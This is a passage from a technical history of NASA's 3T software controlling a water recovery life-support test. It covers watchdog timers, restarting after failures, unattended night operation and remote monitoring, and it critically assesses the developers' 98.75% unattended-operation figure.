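The suspension was very narrow, since the procedure still detected low pressure and warned of it, and the processor's other controls could keep working. Staff might have got the same result by lowering the pressure limit before each purge and raising it afterwards, but they would have had to remember to raise it, whereas the timer restored the protection automatically.

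The 20-minute timer was also the safer choice. If a purge took longer, the worst likely result was an unnecessary shutdown. Without a time limit, a forgotten flag could have disabled the shutdown overnight, when nobody was in the laboratory to respond to the warning.

Some risk remained while the timer ran. If a tube began to leak during a purge, the software would issue a warning but leave the pumps on. The person purging the tube would be expecting the same warning and might ignore it, though they might still notice the leak because they were standing beside the equipment. If they finished in five minutes and left, the shutdown could stay disabled for another fifteen with nobody there. Purging all eight tubes separately, with a new 20-minute period for each, could disable it for up to 160 minutes in total.

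A second, lower pressure limit that applied regardless of the flag might have caught a serious leak, but only if leaks lowered the pressure further than purges did. The developers did not publish the pressures.

### When the software's record is wrong

When the timer ran out, 3T re-enabled the shutdown without checking how the staff had left the tubes. If someone had left a hand-operated valve open, 3T could detect it only through its effect on other readings. A large pressure drop would then have triggered the shutdown, but a small one might have gone unnoticed.

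In any system that passes work back and forth between people and software, the software's record of its surroundings and of the task may be out of date when a person finishes their part. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe this problem in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, for a robot arm controlled by 3T. The person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot's next step relies on or, more commonly, may have put a tool down at a slightly different angle than expected.

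3T handled manual changes mainly through its success tests, which let the sequencer skip a step that someone had already done by hand. If an engineer had stopped a pump, for example, the next procedure that needed it stopped would move on to the following step. The team later used the same tests to restart the system after power cuts.

The sequencer still needed a method that fit the situation. Manual work can leave the equipment in a combination of states that no programmer planned for, even if every sensor reports correctly.

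The checks also depend on what the sensors can measure. The following examples are based on the water system's instruments:

| What a person did | What 3T could detect |
|---|---|
| Turned a motorised valve | The new position, from the valve's signal lines |
| Left a nitrifier pump off | A change in tube pressure, after several minutes |
| Left a hand valve open | A change in pressure or flow, if it was large enough |
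| Fitted an evaporation wick badly | Possibly poorer water, some time later |
| Entered the wrong calibration for a sensor | Nothing directly, because the wrong readings would look normal |

People could supply some of the missing information. Schreckenghost's list of user functions includes changing the contents of the sequencer's memory, and the purge flag was a simple use of this. But the person had to remember to make the update and get it right, and someone who forgot to close a valve would probably not think to report it as open.

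### Lessons from robot arms

The same developers worked on this problem with robot arms, where mistakes in the record show up quickly because the arm reaches for something that is no longer there. In the solution Kortenkamp and colleagues describe, the planner assigns each step to the robot or to a person. While the person works, the sequencer checks off their steps without carrying them out. The robot then uses its ordinary error-recovery procedures to handle any small remaining differences.

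In one project, a person and a robot arm maintained a bay of experiments. Only the person could remove the blanket that shielded the bay, so the sequencer waited for a colour camera to detect that the blanket was gone before it started the robot's first job.

An earlier phase of the project kept its record up to date by regularly scanning the whole work area with cameras, which could be slow and resource-intensive. The developers switched to looking for an object only when a task needed it, and only if its recorded position was old or an operation had just failed. The water system's readings were normally only seconds old, so the difficulty there was tracking changes that no instrument measured.

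The developers also used 3T to follow astronauts as they operated the space shuttle's robot arm during two flights, in November 1996 and February 1997. The software ran on the ground and identified each step from the shuttle's data. It kept track of their progress when data dropped out or the crew skipped procedures. In a simulator, it also prompted the operator to carry out each manual step and then verified the result.

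Dorais and colleagues imagine similar help on Mars, with software that warns a crew member who has not turned off the evaporation system before removing its wick. They also describe Remote Agent, a spacecraft control system that compares readings with a model of the equipment. If a sensor shows a valve as closed but the other readings make sense only if it is open, Remote Agent can infer that the valve is open. Such a model might have helped detect an open hand valve in the water system, but only if it had included the valve and the valve's position had affected a reading.

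### How much calibration interrupted

The developers' accounts differ on how much of the automation had to stop when engineers calibrated a sensor. Dorais and colleagues write that the 1997 software adapted automatically when someone took a sensor out of use for calibration or repair. Schreckenghost and colleagues appear to say two different things in their 2002 paper. They cite calibration as an example of work that required engineers to suspend automatic control temporarily, but also say that a person or the software could take a sensor offline without impeding that control.

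The accounts are easier to reconcile if calibration consists of two jobs. An engineer first compares the sensor with a known value, then corrects the software that interprets the sensor's readings.

During the comparison, the sensor gives no usable reading of the process. If the software has another sensor or can work without one, control can continue. Otherwise, the engineer has to suspend the procedures that depend on the reading. The two 2002 statements could therefore both be true, but of different sensors.

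An example with invented numbers shows the second job. Suppose a pressure gauge sends a count of 1,000 at 100 kilopascals and 3,000 at 300. The software converts the count with this equation:

pressure = 0.1 × count

Months later, the gauge sends 1,100 and 3,100 at the same two pressures, so the display reads 10 kilopascals too high. The engineer needs a new equation:

pressure = 0.1 × count − 10

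In the water system, engineers who changed an equation had to recompile the device skill and restart it.

Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote in 2001 of stopping the control software for a handover. Bonasso and colleagues later described stopping one subsystem for a few seconds. Their account is more convincing for the water test, because engineers had grouped the instruments by subsystem and the other three subsystems' skills could keep running. The 2001 paper also covers the gas transfer software, and Kortenkamp and colleagues may have been describing older practice or using a loose term for one subsystem's software.

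The few seconds cover only the restart. Engineers also needed time to test the sensor and prepare the new code, and the sensor might have been out of use for part of that time. None of these accounts gives the total time or the number of calibrations. Storing the calibration values as adjustable settings would have avoided the restart, but someone would still have had to test the sensor.

### Who decides when control changes hands

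In both Houston tests, people generally decided when to take control and when to give it back. The team kept this principle in later software for written procedures. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) says that the team's approach differs from others because a person decides whether each step is manual or automatic. The team wanted operators to automate more steps as they gained experience and trust, as far as the available instruments and the mission's rules allowed.

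Other researchers have designed software that makes this decision itself. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) define adjustable autonomy as the strategies a software agent uses to choose whether it, a person or another agent should make a decision. They distinguish between user-based and agent-based forms. The 3T team cited a 2001 paper on adjustable autonomy that Tambe wrote with Scerri and Pynadath, alongside its own work.

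It can be better for software to act without a person's answer than to wait for one. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe Electric Elves, which gave each person in an organisation a software assistant. The assistant tracked the person's location and could reschedule a meeting they were going to miss. Someone stuck elsewhere may be unable to answer a question about the meeting, and the other attendees lose time while the assistant waits for a reply.

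Life support has a similar problem, since hours could pass between the control engineers' checks. If people alone decide when to step in, a problem that needs their judgement may wait that long. Software that can alert the engineers when it needs help could bring them in sooner. Dorais and colleagues add that such software is easier to design than a system that has to handle every situation by itself.

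In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) take this idea further for remotely operated vehicles. The robot works as a peer and asks the person for help, and the person is not always in charge. They treat the person as an imprecise and limited source of information, much like the robot's other components.

There are also good reasons to leave the decision with people. A person may have information that the software lacks, such as a colleague's plan to purge a tube in ten minutes. Engineers working on a pump need to know that the software will not suddenly take back control of it or hand them another job. And software can ask for help at the right time only if it can recognise when it cannot handle a situation. In 2002, Schreckenghost and colleagues listed this ability among the remaining challenges.

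By default, the software for the experiment bay asked the user before each basic operation whether the robot or the person should do it, although the user could tell the robot to finish the remaining work by itself. Asking this often is reasonable for a short job with someone present, but a water system that asked every time it turned a valve would need a full-time operator again.

In practice, 3T combined both approaches. The 1997 software sounded alarms when it required human intervention and prompted engineers for laboratory results that its sensors could not provide, but the engineers decided whether to take control. In the water test, a person started the purge period and the software ended it.

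Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted their robots to wait safely until a person was ready to take over. The water processor could not stop and wait, so its control system needed a safe way to keep the equipment running if nobody answered a request for help.

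## Keeping the hardware safe when the control system fails

The four water subsystems had no protection against a sequencer failure when they all began running together in December 2000. Bonasso and colleagues report that about every six weeks, a faulty data packet arriving over the laboratory network stopped the sequencer. Two of these failures damaged equipment before the control engineers found a remedy.

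### From a bad packet to uncontrolled pumps

The control programs exchanged messages through a central server, which is how a fault in one program spread to the others:

1. A faulty packet produced data that the sequencer could not process, and the sequencer stopped.
2. Messages for the sequencer kept arriving at the server, but the sequencer no longer read them.
3. After about an hour, the backlog crashed the server.
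4. The crash brought down every program connected to the server, including the skill managers and the displays that logged the readings.
5. The electronic boards that drove the pumps and valves kept their last settings.

The backlog could grow quickly because each of the four skill managers broadcast its readings every 15 seconds, for a total of 960 broadcasts an hour.

Bonasso and colleagues write that these failures "inevitably" came at night, after the control engineers' last check at about 11 pm and before the laboratory staff arrived five or six hours later. Chance is unlikely to explain this timing. If the failures had happened at random hours, only about a quarter would have fallen within a six-hour window, and the odds of eight in a row doing so are about 1 in 65,000. Some regular night-time activity on the network may have corrupted the packets. Alternatively, the sequencer may also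 have stopped during the day, but staff restarted it before the server crashed and remembered only the night-time failures.

### Air in the beds and membranes

In one of the damaging failures, the air evaporation system's condensate pump was on when control stopped. The pump emptied the condensate tank and then pushed air into the ion exchange beds of the post-processing system. Staff had to shut the system down and repack the beds by hand.

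The other failure happened while the biological water processor was adjusting the level in its gas-liquid separator, with the feed pump running slower than usual. The reverse osmosis unit kept drawing water from the separator until none was left, then drew air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them.

A slow feed pump is harmless for a few minutes, because the software soon speeds it up again. The trouble comes from leaving it slow:

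change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

As an invented example, suppose 70 millilitres a minute enter the separator and 80 leave. The separator loses 50 millilitres in five minutes, but 600 in an hour. If it held 2 litres at the start, it would be empty after three hours and twenty minutes, well before anyone arrived in the morning.

The engineers had already written procedures that should have prevented both accidents. One controlled the condensate pump according to the level in its tank, and another checked that the separator held enough water for the reverse osmosis unit. The condensate procedure ran in the sequencer, and the separator check probably did too, since it compared two subsystems. At least one of the automatic shutdowns was also a RAP. The equipment therefore lost much of its protection when the sequencer stopped.

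This also means the danger probably began before the server crashed. Bonasso and colleagues say the pumps and valves kept their last settings when the skill managers failed. But if only the sequencer could turn off the condensate pump, the pump would have stayed on after the sequencer failed an hour earlier.

### A timer in the lowest tier

Under cognizant failure, the sequencer was meant to put the equipment into a safe state, but it could not do so once it had stopped. The planner could not have done so either, because its commands reached the equipment through the sequencer.

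The skill managers were directly connected to the pumps and valves, so the control engineers gave each one a watchdog timer, which measured the time since the sequencer last communicated with it. If this exceeded five minutes, the skill manager put its own subsystem into a protected state. It could do this without a message from another computer, so the protection worked whether the sequencer had stopped communicating because of a bad packet, a broken cable or a failed workstation.

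The watchdogs did not repair the sequencer or clear the backlog, so the server could still crash later and bring down the skill managers. By then, however, the last settings on the boards would be the protective ones. The times below are for a sequencer that stopped just after the last evening check:

| Time since the sequencer stopped | Without watchdogs | With watchdogs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Pumps still on their old settings | Each subsystem enters its protected state |
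| About 1 hour | Server and skill managers crash, and the old settings remain | The same programs may crash, but the protective settings remain |
| 5 to 6 hours | Staff arrive and may find damage | Staff arrive and find the equipment idle |

The watchdogs therefore cut the longest time that pumps could run without supervision from about six hours to five minutes. Damage was still possible, because a pump might empty a nearly dry tank in less than five minutes. A shorter limit would have reduced that risk, but brief network delays would have stopped the water system more often. Bonasso and colleagues do not explain how they chose five minutes.

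The timers also made the failure visible. The remote displays had received data only from the skill managers, which kept broadcasting normally for the first hour after the sequencer stopped, so an engineer who checked during that hour might have seen nothing wrong. With the watchdogs in place, the water processor's skill manager sent the displays a warning that it had lost contact with the sequencer. Engineers could see how long the two had been out of contact and use a time-stamped entry in an error log to look up the readings from just before the failure.

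The team installed the watchdogs soon after restarting the test in March 2001 and reports that the watchdogs protected the equipment from network failures for the rest of the test. At one failure every six weeks, the network would have failed roughly six to nine more times before the system shut down, depending on whether the antibiotics study is counted. At the same rate, it would have failed only about twice between January and March 2001, so if the two accidents happened in those months, nearly every unprotected failure did damage. These numbers are small, but the mechanism is simple enough to make the developers' claim convincing.

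### What "safe" meant for each subsystem

The skill managers could not all respond by switching everything off. Bonasso and colleagues describe two of the protected states. The air evaporation system turned off its heaters and condensate pump. The biological water processor turned off the pumps that brought water in and sent it out, so that it could run alone.

The evaporation system could safely shut down, but the processor's bacteria could survive only five or six hours without circulating water. Isolating the processor from neighbouring systems kept the separator from emptying or overflowing, and the recirculation pump could keep the water moving. This worked only temporarily because the bacteria would eventually use up the nutrients in the water.

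A subsystem's protected state also had to take account of connected equipment. The evaporation system's condensate pump damaged beds in the post-processing system, so turning off the pump protected a different subsystem. Stopping the flow of waste water into the processor would have made matters worse if the reverse osmosis unit had kept emptying the separator. Because all four skill managers depended on the same sequencer, their timers would normally have run out at about the same time.

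If a fault cut off only one skill manager, the sequencer could continue to run the other three subsystems, but it would have no fresh readings from the fourth. Biswas and colleagues later covered this kind of situation in their requirements for a habitat's control system, which had to isolate faults before they spread and take one subsystem out of service without interrupting the others.

### Memory leaks and failed computers

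Some failures built up over weeks, such as memory leaks, in which a program does not release memory after using it. The control engineers found leaks in all the software they had developed and installed in the water laboratory, including the skill managers, the sequencer and the programs that received their messages.

A small leak is hard to find because an ordinary test ends long before the memory runs out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program loses 100 bytes each time it broadcasts its readings. At one broadcast every 15 seconds, it loses 24 kilobytes an hour, which nobody is likely to notice in an afternoon of testing. At that rate, it would use up 32 megabytes of spare memory in about eight weeks. A leak of this size would not have affected 3T's earlier robots, because their runs were short.

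Bonasso and colleagues recommend running such software for several days before delivery while measuring its memory use. A leak takes much longer than that to cause a failure, but several days is enough to show a steady rise in memory use. In the invented example, the leak would use about 1.7 megabytes in three days.

The watchdogs gave only partial protection against memory leaks. If the sequencer ran out of memory and stopped, the skill managers would respond after five minutes. But if a skill manager ran out of memory, its watchdog would probably fail too, because both were part of the same program.

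The computer failures that made the team replace most of its machines exposed the same weakness. A workstation failure would stop the sequencer and trigger the watchdogs, but if a processor in the equipment rack failed, its skill manager and watchdog would both stop. A separate electronic timer that switched the pumps to safe settings could have covered this case, but it would have added another part that might fail.

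The developers later dealt with the problem by adding spare computers. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Kowing (2007), in *Distributed, Embedded Control for Life Support Development*, describe replacing the large racks with small controllers built into the equipment. When one controller failed, its control code could move automatically to another. They report that the new design greatly reduced the time life-support equipment was out of service because of component failures.

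### Power cuts

The water facility lost power five or six times during the test. Each time, the pumps stopped and the valves stayed where they were. This was easier on the pumps, beds and membranes than a software crash, which left the pumps running:

| What failed | Pumps | Valves | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill managers | Kept their last speeds | Kept their last positions | Air pumped into beds or membranes |
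| A control rack's power supply | Speeds reset to zero | Not reported | Loss of the bacteria |
| Power to the facility | Off | Kept their last positions | Loss of the bacteria |

No program could keep water circulating during a power cut, so the bacteria's survival depended on how soon someone restored the flow. In the worst case, power failed just after the 11 pm check and nobody arrived until 4 or 5 am, which was about as long as the bacteria could survive without it. By the time of the full test, staff had learned to revive the bacteria after an interruption of this length, and Bonasso and colleagues write that power cuts caused little trouble.

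The staff's skill therefore did more than the software to limit the harm from power cuts. A longer outage, or a late start one morning, could still have killed the bacteria. Backup power for the recirculation pump would have reduced that risk.

### Restarting from a saved state

After a power cut or one of the roughly 25 hardware halts, the staff had to restart four subsystems, each of which might have stopped partway through a different operation. Working out by hand what each had been doing was slow and error-prone. The control engineers therefore wrote a RAP that saved the state of the whole water system to a file every 30 seconds. When the staff restarted the system, the sequencer read the last entry and used it to decide how to continue.

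Bonasso and colleagues give the example of a reverse osmosis unit that stopped 20 minutes into its secondary phase, when brine circulates through the smaller inner loop. The sequencer would restart it as follows:

1. Read from the file that the unit was in its secondary phase and had been there for 20 minutes.
2. Check the valves and move any that were not in position for that phase.
3. Check the pumps and start any that should be running.
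4. Set the phase timer to 20 minutes.
5. Resume monitoring the phase.

The file supplied information that no sensor could measure, such as how much of the phase had passed. For the valves and pumps, the sequencer relied on the success tests in its ordinary procedures, so the engineers did not have to write a separate restart procedure for every combination of settings.

Restoring the timer mattered because the brine in the loop was already partly concentrated. If the timer had restarted from zero, the phase could have lasted 20 minutes too long and left the brine saltier than intended. Going back to the primary phase would have drawn new waste water into a loop that still held old brine.

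Saving the state every 30 seconds was frequent enough for equipment this slow, because the saved time could be at most 30 seconds out of date, or about 0.2% of a typical four-and-a-half-hour cycle.

The file was a less reliable record of what had happened since the stoppage. If a bad packet stopped the sequencer, state saving stopped too, and the watchdogs changed the pump settings five minutes later. The last entry would then show the old settings, but the success tests could detect and correct the difference. Other changes were harder to detect. After a five-hour power cut, a timer set to 20 minutes was a good indication of the brine's condition, but not of the condition of the nearby bacteria, which had gone five hours without circulating water.

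## Leaving the system unattended

The staff had agreed to leave the laboratory empty at night, so a fault in the water system could go unnoticed for five or six hours. They took most of a year to reach that agreement, and the failure of one power supply nearly ended it.

In 1997, 3T ran the gas transfer system day and night, but people stayed in the control room to tend other equipment. Bonasso and colleagues write that the life-support teams therefore never had to hand over total control to the software. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues add in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that each earlier test had a different group of users, so the confidence one group gained did not pass to the next.

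The control engineers expected the water team to be reluctant to supervise the system from an office. Schreckenghost and colleagues thought this was too radical a change to be accepted quickly, so they planned to show first that automatic control saved time and to support remote supervision later.

While the hardware groups were setting their goals for the water test, the control engineers proposed that the system should run unattended 95% of the time. That left 8.4 hours a week, or about one working day, for attending to the controls. The engineers chose this goal partly to get the water team thinking about autonomous operation. "Unattended" meant that nobody had to watch the controls, though staff still worked in the laboratory by day.

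### The failing power supply

The biological water processor and the reverse osmosis unit began running together in April 2000. At first, nobody stayed in the laboratory after the last check at about 11 pm. Then the power supply in the rack that held the processor's control computers began to fail. When the computers reset, the pump speeds went to zero and water stopped circulating past the bacteria. The bacteria could survive only five or six hours without this feed, and staff found them dead in the morning.

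New colonies took two weeks to establish. The water team assigned people to watch the control system around the clock, but nobody knew why the computers had reset. After a restart, the software ran for days before the next reset, so there was little to examine in between.

After the resets became more frequent over a weekend, the water team took both subsystems off automatic control. The pumps and valves then ran "open loop", meaning no program adjusted them in response to sensor readings.

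The control engineers replaced the power supply, and the new one was still working when they wrote their account. Even so, the water team waited two weeks before restoring automatic control. The team kept the round-the-clock shifts until the software detected a failed pump in the nitrifier. Bonasso and colleagues write that this happened "two weeks later", probably meaning after automatic control resumed. If so, the shifts continued for about a month after the repair.

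### Was manual running safer?

The water team judged a hardware failure in either subsystem far less likely than a catastrophic failure of the controls. This was sensible that weekend, because the controls had failed repeatedly within a few weeks for unknown reasons, and the developers mention no pump failures from the same period. Someone was also on duty day and night and could respond if a pump stopped.

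But the comparison did not cover how the controls responded to hardware failures. Under manual control, a person had to notice a stopped pump or a falling water level that the software would normally have detected. Manual control was therefore safer only while someone was there, and would have been a poor choice for running the equipment unattended overnight.

The nitrifier pump failed within about a month of the repair, so hardware failures were not especially rare. During the later test of all four subsystems, the roughly 25 hardware halts outnumbered the network failures that stopped the sequencer. Because that system was larger and had a repaired control rack, the comparison does not show that the team was wrong in the spring of 2000, only that the reasoning would not have justified running manually for the whole test.

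The power supply was hardware, and 3T's code had not caused the resets, but they still affected the bacteria and whether staff could go home. The control engineers concluded that automation must last longer than the hardware it controls. They never met this standard literally, because they had to replace almost every control computer. A more practical standard is that the controls should prevent more harm by catching other failures than they cause through their own.

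The repair alone did not end the shifts, perhaps because the computers had previously run for days between resets, so a short period without trouble was weak evidence that the fault was gone. When the controls caught the failed pump, the water team gained evidence that they could protect the equipment. It was only one case, but the team had been looking for a reason to trust the controls, and a new power supply could only remove a source of doubt.

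### Permission to leave at night

The shifts ended in 2000, but permission did not carry over automatically to the complete system. When the formal test of all four subsystems began in January 2001, the manager of the water team again required someone to be present at night and on weekends:

| Period | Automatic control | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the two-subsystem test, spring 2000 | On | Nobody overnight |
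| After the bacteria first died | On | Around the clock |
| After the weekend of frequent resets | Off | Around the clock |
| From two weeks after the repair | On | Around the clock |
| After the software caught the failed pump | On | Round-the-clock shifts ended |
| First two weeks of January 2001 | On | Remote monitoring during the workweek, with a test team member present at night and on weekends |
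| February 2001 to April 15, 2002 | On | Unattended, with periodic checks |

Freed and colleagues later wrote that the life-support group let the system run unattended at night after three months of operation, rather than one. Bonasso and Kortenkamp worked on both accounts. Freed and colleagues may have counted from December 2000, when all four subsystems first ran together, or they may have confused this permission with another three-month period, January to March 2001, when the test engineers still wanted to be able to command the equipment at every level.

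The date matters because the control engineers installed the watchdog timers only after the test restarted in March. If the manager gave permission at the end of January, the system ran unattended for more than a month without the timers. The earlier date is more likely because Bonasso and colleagues give the stages in order, and the network failures that damaged equipment before the timers existed happened while the laboratory was empty.

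Freed and colleagues give the timers and other improvements as reasons the water team came to trust the software. If the earlier date is right, the team already trusted it, and the timers can only have helped to keep that trust. Night shifts had started in 2000 after a single loss of bacteria, but neither account says that the manager brought them back after air damaged the filter beds and membranes. By 2001 the water team had more experience with the controls, and the control engineers could explain what caused the failures and offer a remedy.

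### Checks every six hours

Continuous watching in eight-hour shifts would have taken 21 shifts a week. Instead, an engineer on the control team's duty roster checked the system every six hours, including on weekends, or 28 times a week. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe three to four checks a day by a "prime" engineer, a role that rotated weekly. The prime engineer was also on call to go to the laboratory.

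With six hours between checks, a fault that began at a random time and set off no alarm would run for an average of three hours before the next check. That delay was acceptable for a slow loss of water quality but left almost no margin for the bacteria.

In *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson describe how an engineer checked the system. The engineer first looked at diagrams of its current state. If something seemed wrong, the engineer searched tables of logged data for the cause, and went to the laboratory if the data did not explain the problem or the equipment needed adjusting.

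The engineers interrupted their other work for these checks because the software had no general way of calling them. A later test of the post-processing system, in 2004, used new software that sent pager messages. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues report in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* that its first real alarm came at 5:30 am on January 28. The prime engineer did not find out until 9:00 because the pager had a dead battery. Colleagues who reached the laboratory first saw the problem but did not phone, because they assumed that the pager had worked.

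That three-and-a-half-hour delay was longer than the average wait under the old roster. Forgotten or switched-off pagers later delayed some notices by up to ten hours. Automatic alerts shorten the response only if they reach the engineers, and engineers who rely on them have less reason to check the system themselves. After the January failure, the team gave every control engineer a pager and reminded staff to phone as well.

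### Weekly approval of changes

After the first month of the test, the control engineers put the code under configuration control, a system for tracking and approving changes, and this was why they met weekly with the water team. Fully unattended operation began at about the same time. The developers do not connect the two, but controlling changes makes sense when nobody is watching, because a mistake in a new procedure could run for hours instead of the few minutes it might last with someone there. The meetings also gave the water engineers a chance to object if a change that made sense in the code was wrong for the equipment or would spoil a comparison between test points.

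Changes to the displays also needed approval. Test engineers had asked for additions to the main screen, such as the time elapsed in each phase of the reverse osmosis cycle. Control engineers could install these without disturbing the control code, and Bonasso and colleagues write that the water team appreciated how quickly approved changes appeared. Waiting for the weekly meeting could still delay a simple improvement by several days, a short time in a test that lasted more than a year.

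### Viewing without commanding

In 1997, the rules restricted both monitoring and control to the control room. For the water test, the control engineers adapted their displays to run on the staff's office computers. The duty engineer, when elsewhere, could connect through a NASA dial-up line or read the logs on a web page. The displays showed tank levels and pump speeds on a diagram of each subsystem, and clicking on a part showed more detail. Limited funding kept the project small, but staff soon asked for more remote features than the developers could afford to build.

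Nobody could operate the equipment from these displays. Bonasso and colleagues say only that they did not investigate remote commanding "because of security reasons". Viewing was less risky because the skill managers already broadcast their readings, and a viewer could not move a valve. Remote commanding would have required a way to verify who was sending a command and whether that person had permission.

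Even authorised users could cause trouble. Someone at home might restart the air evaporation system while a colleague was replacing its wick, or two engineers might send conflicting commands. The person at home would need prompt confirmation that a command had worked. Remote commands would also have depended on the wider Johnson network, which Freed and colleagues identify as the source of the faulty packets that stopped the sequencer.

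Several times, control engineers or the water team's manager would have found it convenient to restart a subsystem from home or their desks, but the restriction meant someone had to travel to the laboratory. In the 2004 test, travel took up to half the time spent on some repair tasks. Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso later worked on a command and authorization capability to coordinate people with automated control systems.

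### Events between log entries

What the duty engineer could see depended on the connection. The display program received the 15-second readings, but the web page normally showed only the five-minute logs. Membrane cleanings were not the only events that could fall between two log entries. For any event shorter than the logging interval, the chance of appearing in the log is:

chance = length of event ÷ time between entries

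A one-minute rise in pressure would therefore appear only one time in five, and a 15-second pump interruption one time in twenty. An engineer reading the web page afterwards could see normal values before and after a fault but no sign of the fault itself.

The cleanings were the only normal system-level events this short, so the five-minute interval was reasonable for normal operation. But worn sensors and other failing parts often produced brief, intermittent symptoms. Recording the highest and lowest readings in each five-minute period would have preserved many of these symptoms without adding much data.

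### Fading familiarity

Schreckenghost and colleagues warned in 2002 that people who are less involved in routine control may know less about what the system is doing and, without practice, lose their skill at handling faults. People who work away from the equipment also miss what they would have noticed beside it. Bonasso and colleagues expected future users to forget how to operate the displays and to become less familiar with normal readings.

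Freed and colleagues report that during the water test, the life-support engineers kept using the logs for scientific analysis but rarely watched the running hardware. When a fault occurred, they needed "considerable time" to work out the state of the system before and after it.

None of these accounts measures the loss. The developers did not publish how long staff took to diagnose faults early and late in the test, or compare people who checked the system often with people who seldom did. After about six months the staff had become better at finding the causes of faults, which is some evidence against a loss. The effect may have differed by role, since engineers who spent those months tracing faults gained experience, while someone who mainly analysed water quality could become less familiar with the controls.

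To help engineers catch up, the developers put descriptions of the skills and the lead control engineer's operating notes within reach of the displays. Near the end of the test, they also put the sequencer's record of its procedures on the web, so that engineers could trace a fault without going to the laboratory. No important fault occurred during the two-week trial.

Practice drills would have been a better measure of whether the engineers' skills were fading. The team held two in March 2004, during the later post-processing test. For the second, it simulated a fault without telling the engineers when it would happen, while both the prime engineer and the backup were in meetings. The group resolved the problem in about an hour. The team could have repeated such drills over a long unattended run and timed each diagnosis.

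## Judging whether the autonomy worked

Bonasso and colleagues report that the water recovery software ran unattended for 6,684 of the test period's 6,768 hours, or 98.75%. They call this a resounding success, and the figure is high for experimental equipment. It is hard to interpret, though, because their papers are inconsistent about which months it covers and what the developers counted as attendance.

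### Eighty-four missing hours

The two totals differ by 84 hours, and the larger one gives the length of the test period:

6,768 ÷ 24 = 282 days

The last filter bed broke through on December 25, 2001. The published hours equal 282 days, and counting back that far gives the middle of March. The team restarted the test with smaller beds that month, so the percentage seems to cover only the five test points. Bonasso and colleagues also write that the software operated autonomously for sixteen months, which roughly matches January 2001 to April 15, 2002. The published hours cover only 60% of those 470 days.

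The missing 40% includes the weeks before the restart, when the equipment had no watchdog timers. The percentage also leaves out the spring of 2000, when a failing power supply led to the bacteria dying.

The monthly average does not fit the 282 days either. Bonasso and colleagues put downtime at about six hours a month, but 282 days is 9.3 months:

84 ÷ 9.3 ≈ 9 hours a month

84 ÷ 14 = 6 hours a month

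Fourteen months is close to the length of the period from February 2001 to mid-April 2002, when nobody had to stay in the laboratory overnight. The developers may have divided by the wrong number of months. Or the 84 hours of downtime may cover that longer period, in which case the unattended share was about 99.2%.

Schreckenghost and colleagues apply the same 98.75% to a 12-month test, from spring 2001 to spring 2002. Over a full year, the remaining 1.25% would be about 110 hours. All these versions put the share near 99%. The discrepancies matter more for how long the developers can claim to have sustained it, because the only hours they published cover about nine months.

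### Unattended, running or unaided

Schreckenghost and colleagues describe the 98.75% as time when the software operated. Bonasso and colleagues describe it as time when the software ran unattended, and treat the rest as downtime. Neither is the same as time without human help, as some ordinary situations from the water test show:

| Situation | Controls unattended? | Control software running? | No human help? |
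|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation between checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer checking the displays | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff clearing a tube by hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sequencer stopped overnight, equipment in its protected states | Yes | Partly | Only until morning |
| Engineer replacing a control computer | No | No | No |

The 84 hours almost certainly exclude the routine checks. At four a day, engineers would have made 1,128 checks in 282 days, and at four and a half minutes each, the checks alone would have taken more than 84 hours. The total probably also excludes the night and weekend visits to clear tubes.

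It may even leave out some of the equipment's idle time. Hardware failures and power cuts stopped the system about 30 times over the whole test, so perhaps 20 of these fell within the 282 days. That allows about four hours for each, including any repair and any wait for someone to arrive. Faulty network data would have stopped the sequencer another six or seven times, and each failure could have left the equipment idle until morning. The repairs may have been quick, or the developers may have counted only the time when the controls were down.

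The share of time without human help was therefore lower than 98.75%, but the published intervention records are too incomplete to show how much lower. By the developers' measure, the system still did much better than their goal of running unattended 95% of the time. That goal would have allowed 338 hours of attendance over the 282 days, four times what they reported.

A total also doesn't show how long each interruption lasted. The bacteria might have survived 84 separate one-hour stoppages, but a single 84-hour stoppage would have killed them. A crew could tolerate a long stoppage more easily if it had stored water. For a simulated lunar habitat, Biswas and colleagues assumed that four people each used nine litres a day. At that rate, the crew would need 126 litres for an 84-hour stoppage, and the simulated habitat started with 650.

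### What the results support

The tests support the claim that 3T could run life-support equipment for long periods. The gas transfer software ran for more than ten weeks and the water software for more than a year, both far longer than any robot 3T controlled.

There is also good evidence that 3T reduced routine console work. The estimated reduction at the 1997 gas transfer console, more than 80%, is large enough that this conclusion would hold even if the estimate were considerably off. In the water test, the strongest evidence is that the hardware staff agreed to leave the laboratory empty at night, even though they had months of work at stake and had already lost bacteria to a control failure. Freed and colleagues consider this change in working habits a longer-lasting result than the percentage.

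The evidence that 3T could recover from faults is narrower. It handled foreseen faults, such as the failed nitrifier pump, but the engineers added the watchdog timers only after network failures had damaged equipment twice.

### No second controller and no dependent crew

Nobody ran the same equipment with a different controller, so the tests don't establish how much of the result was due to 3T. The nearest thing to a comparison was in spring 2000, when two subsystems ran for at least two weeks without automatic control while people watched the equipment around the clock. Bonasso and colleagues give no water-quality results for that period.

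The developers' explanations differ. Bonasso and colleagues credit the modular design and the use of Lisp, a programming language that let them replace one procedure while the rest of the program kept running. Freed and colleagues, who included Bonasso, report the same 98.75% but attribute it to combining planning with fast reaction. The first explanation fits the water test better, because engineers did most of the planning themselves. It is also less specific to 3T, since other control systems can be modular and allow changes while running.

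A fair comparison would have been expensive. Two identical water systems would soon have diverged because their bacteria would have grown differently. The engineers would also have needed to agree on what to measure. Overland and Hoo (2006), in *System Engineering and Integration of Controls for Advanced Life Support*, found that the field still lacked mature criteria for comparing control architectures in trade studies, which engineers use to choose between designs.

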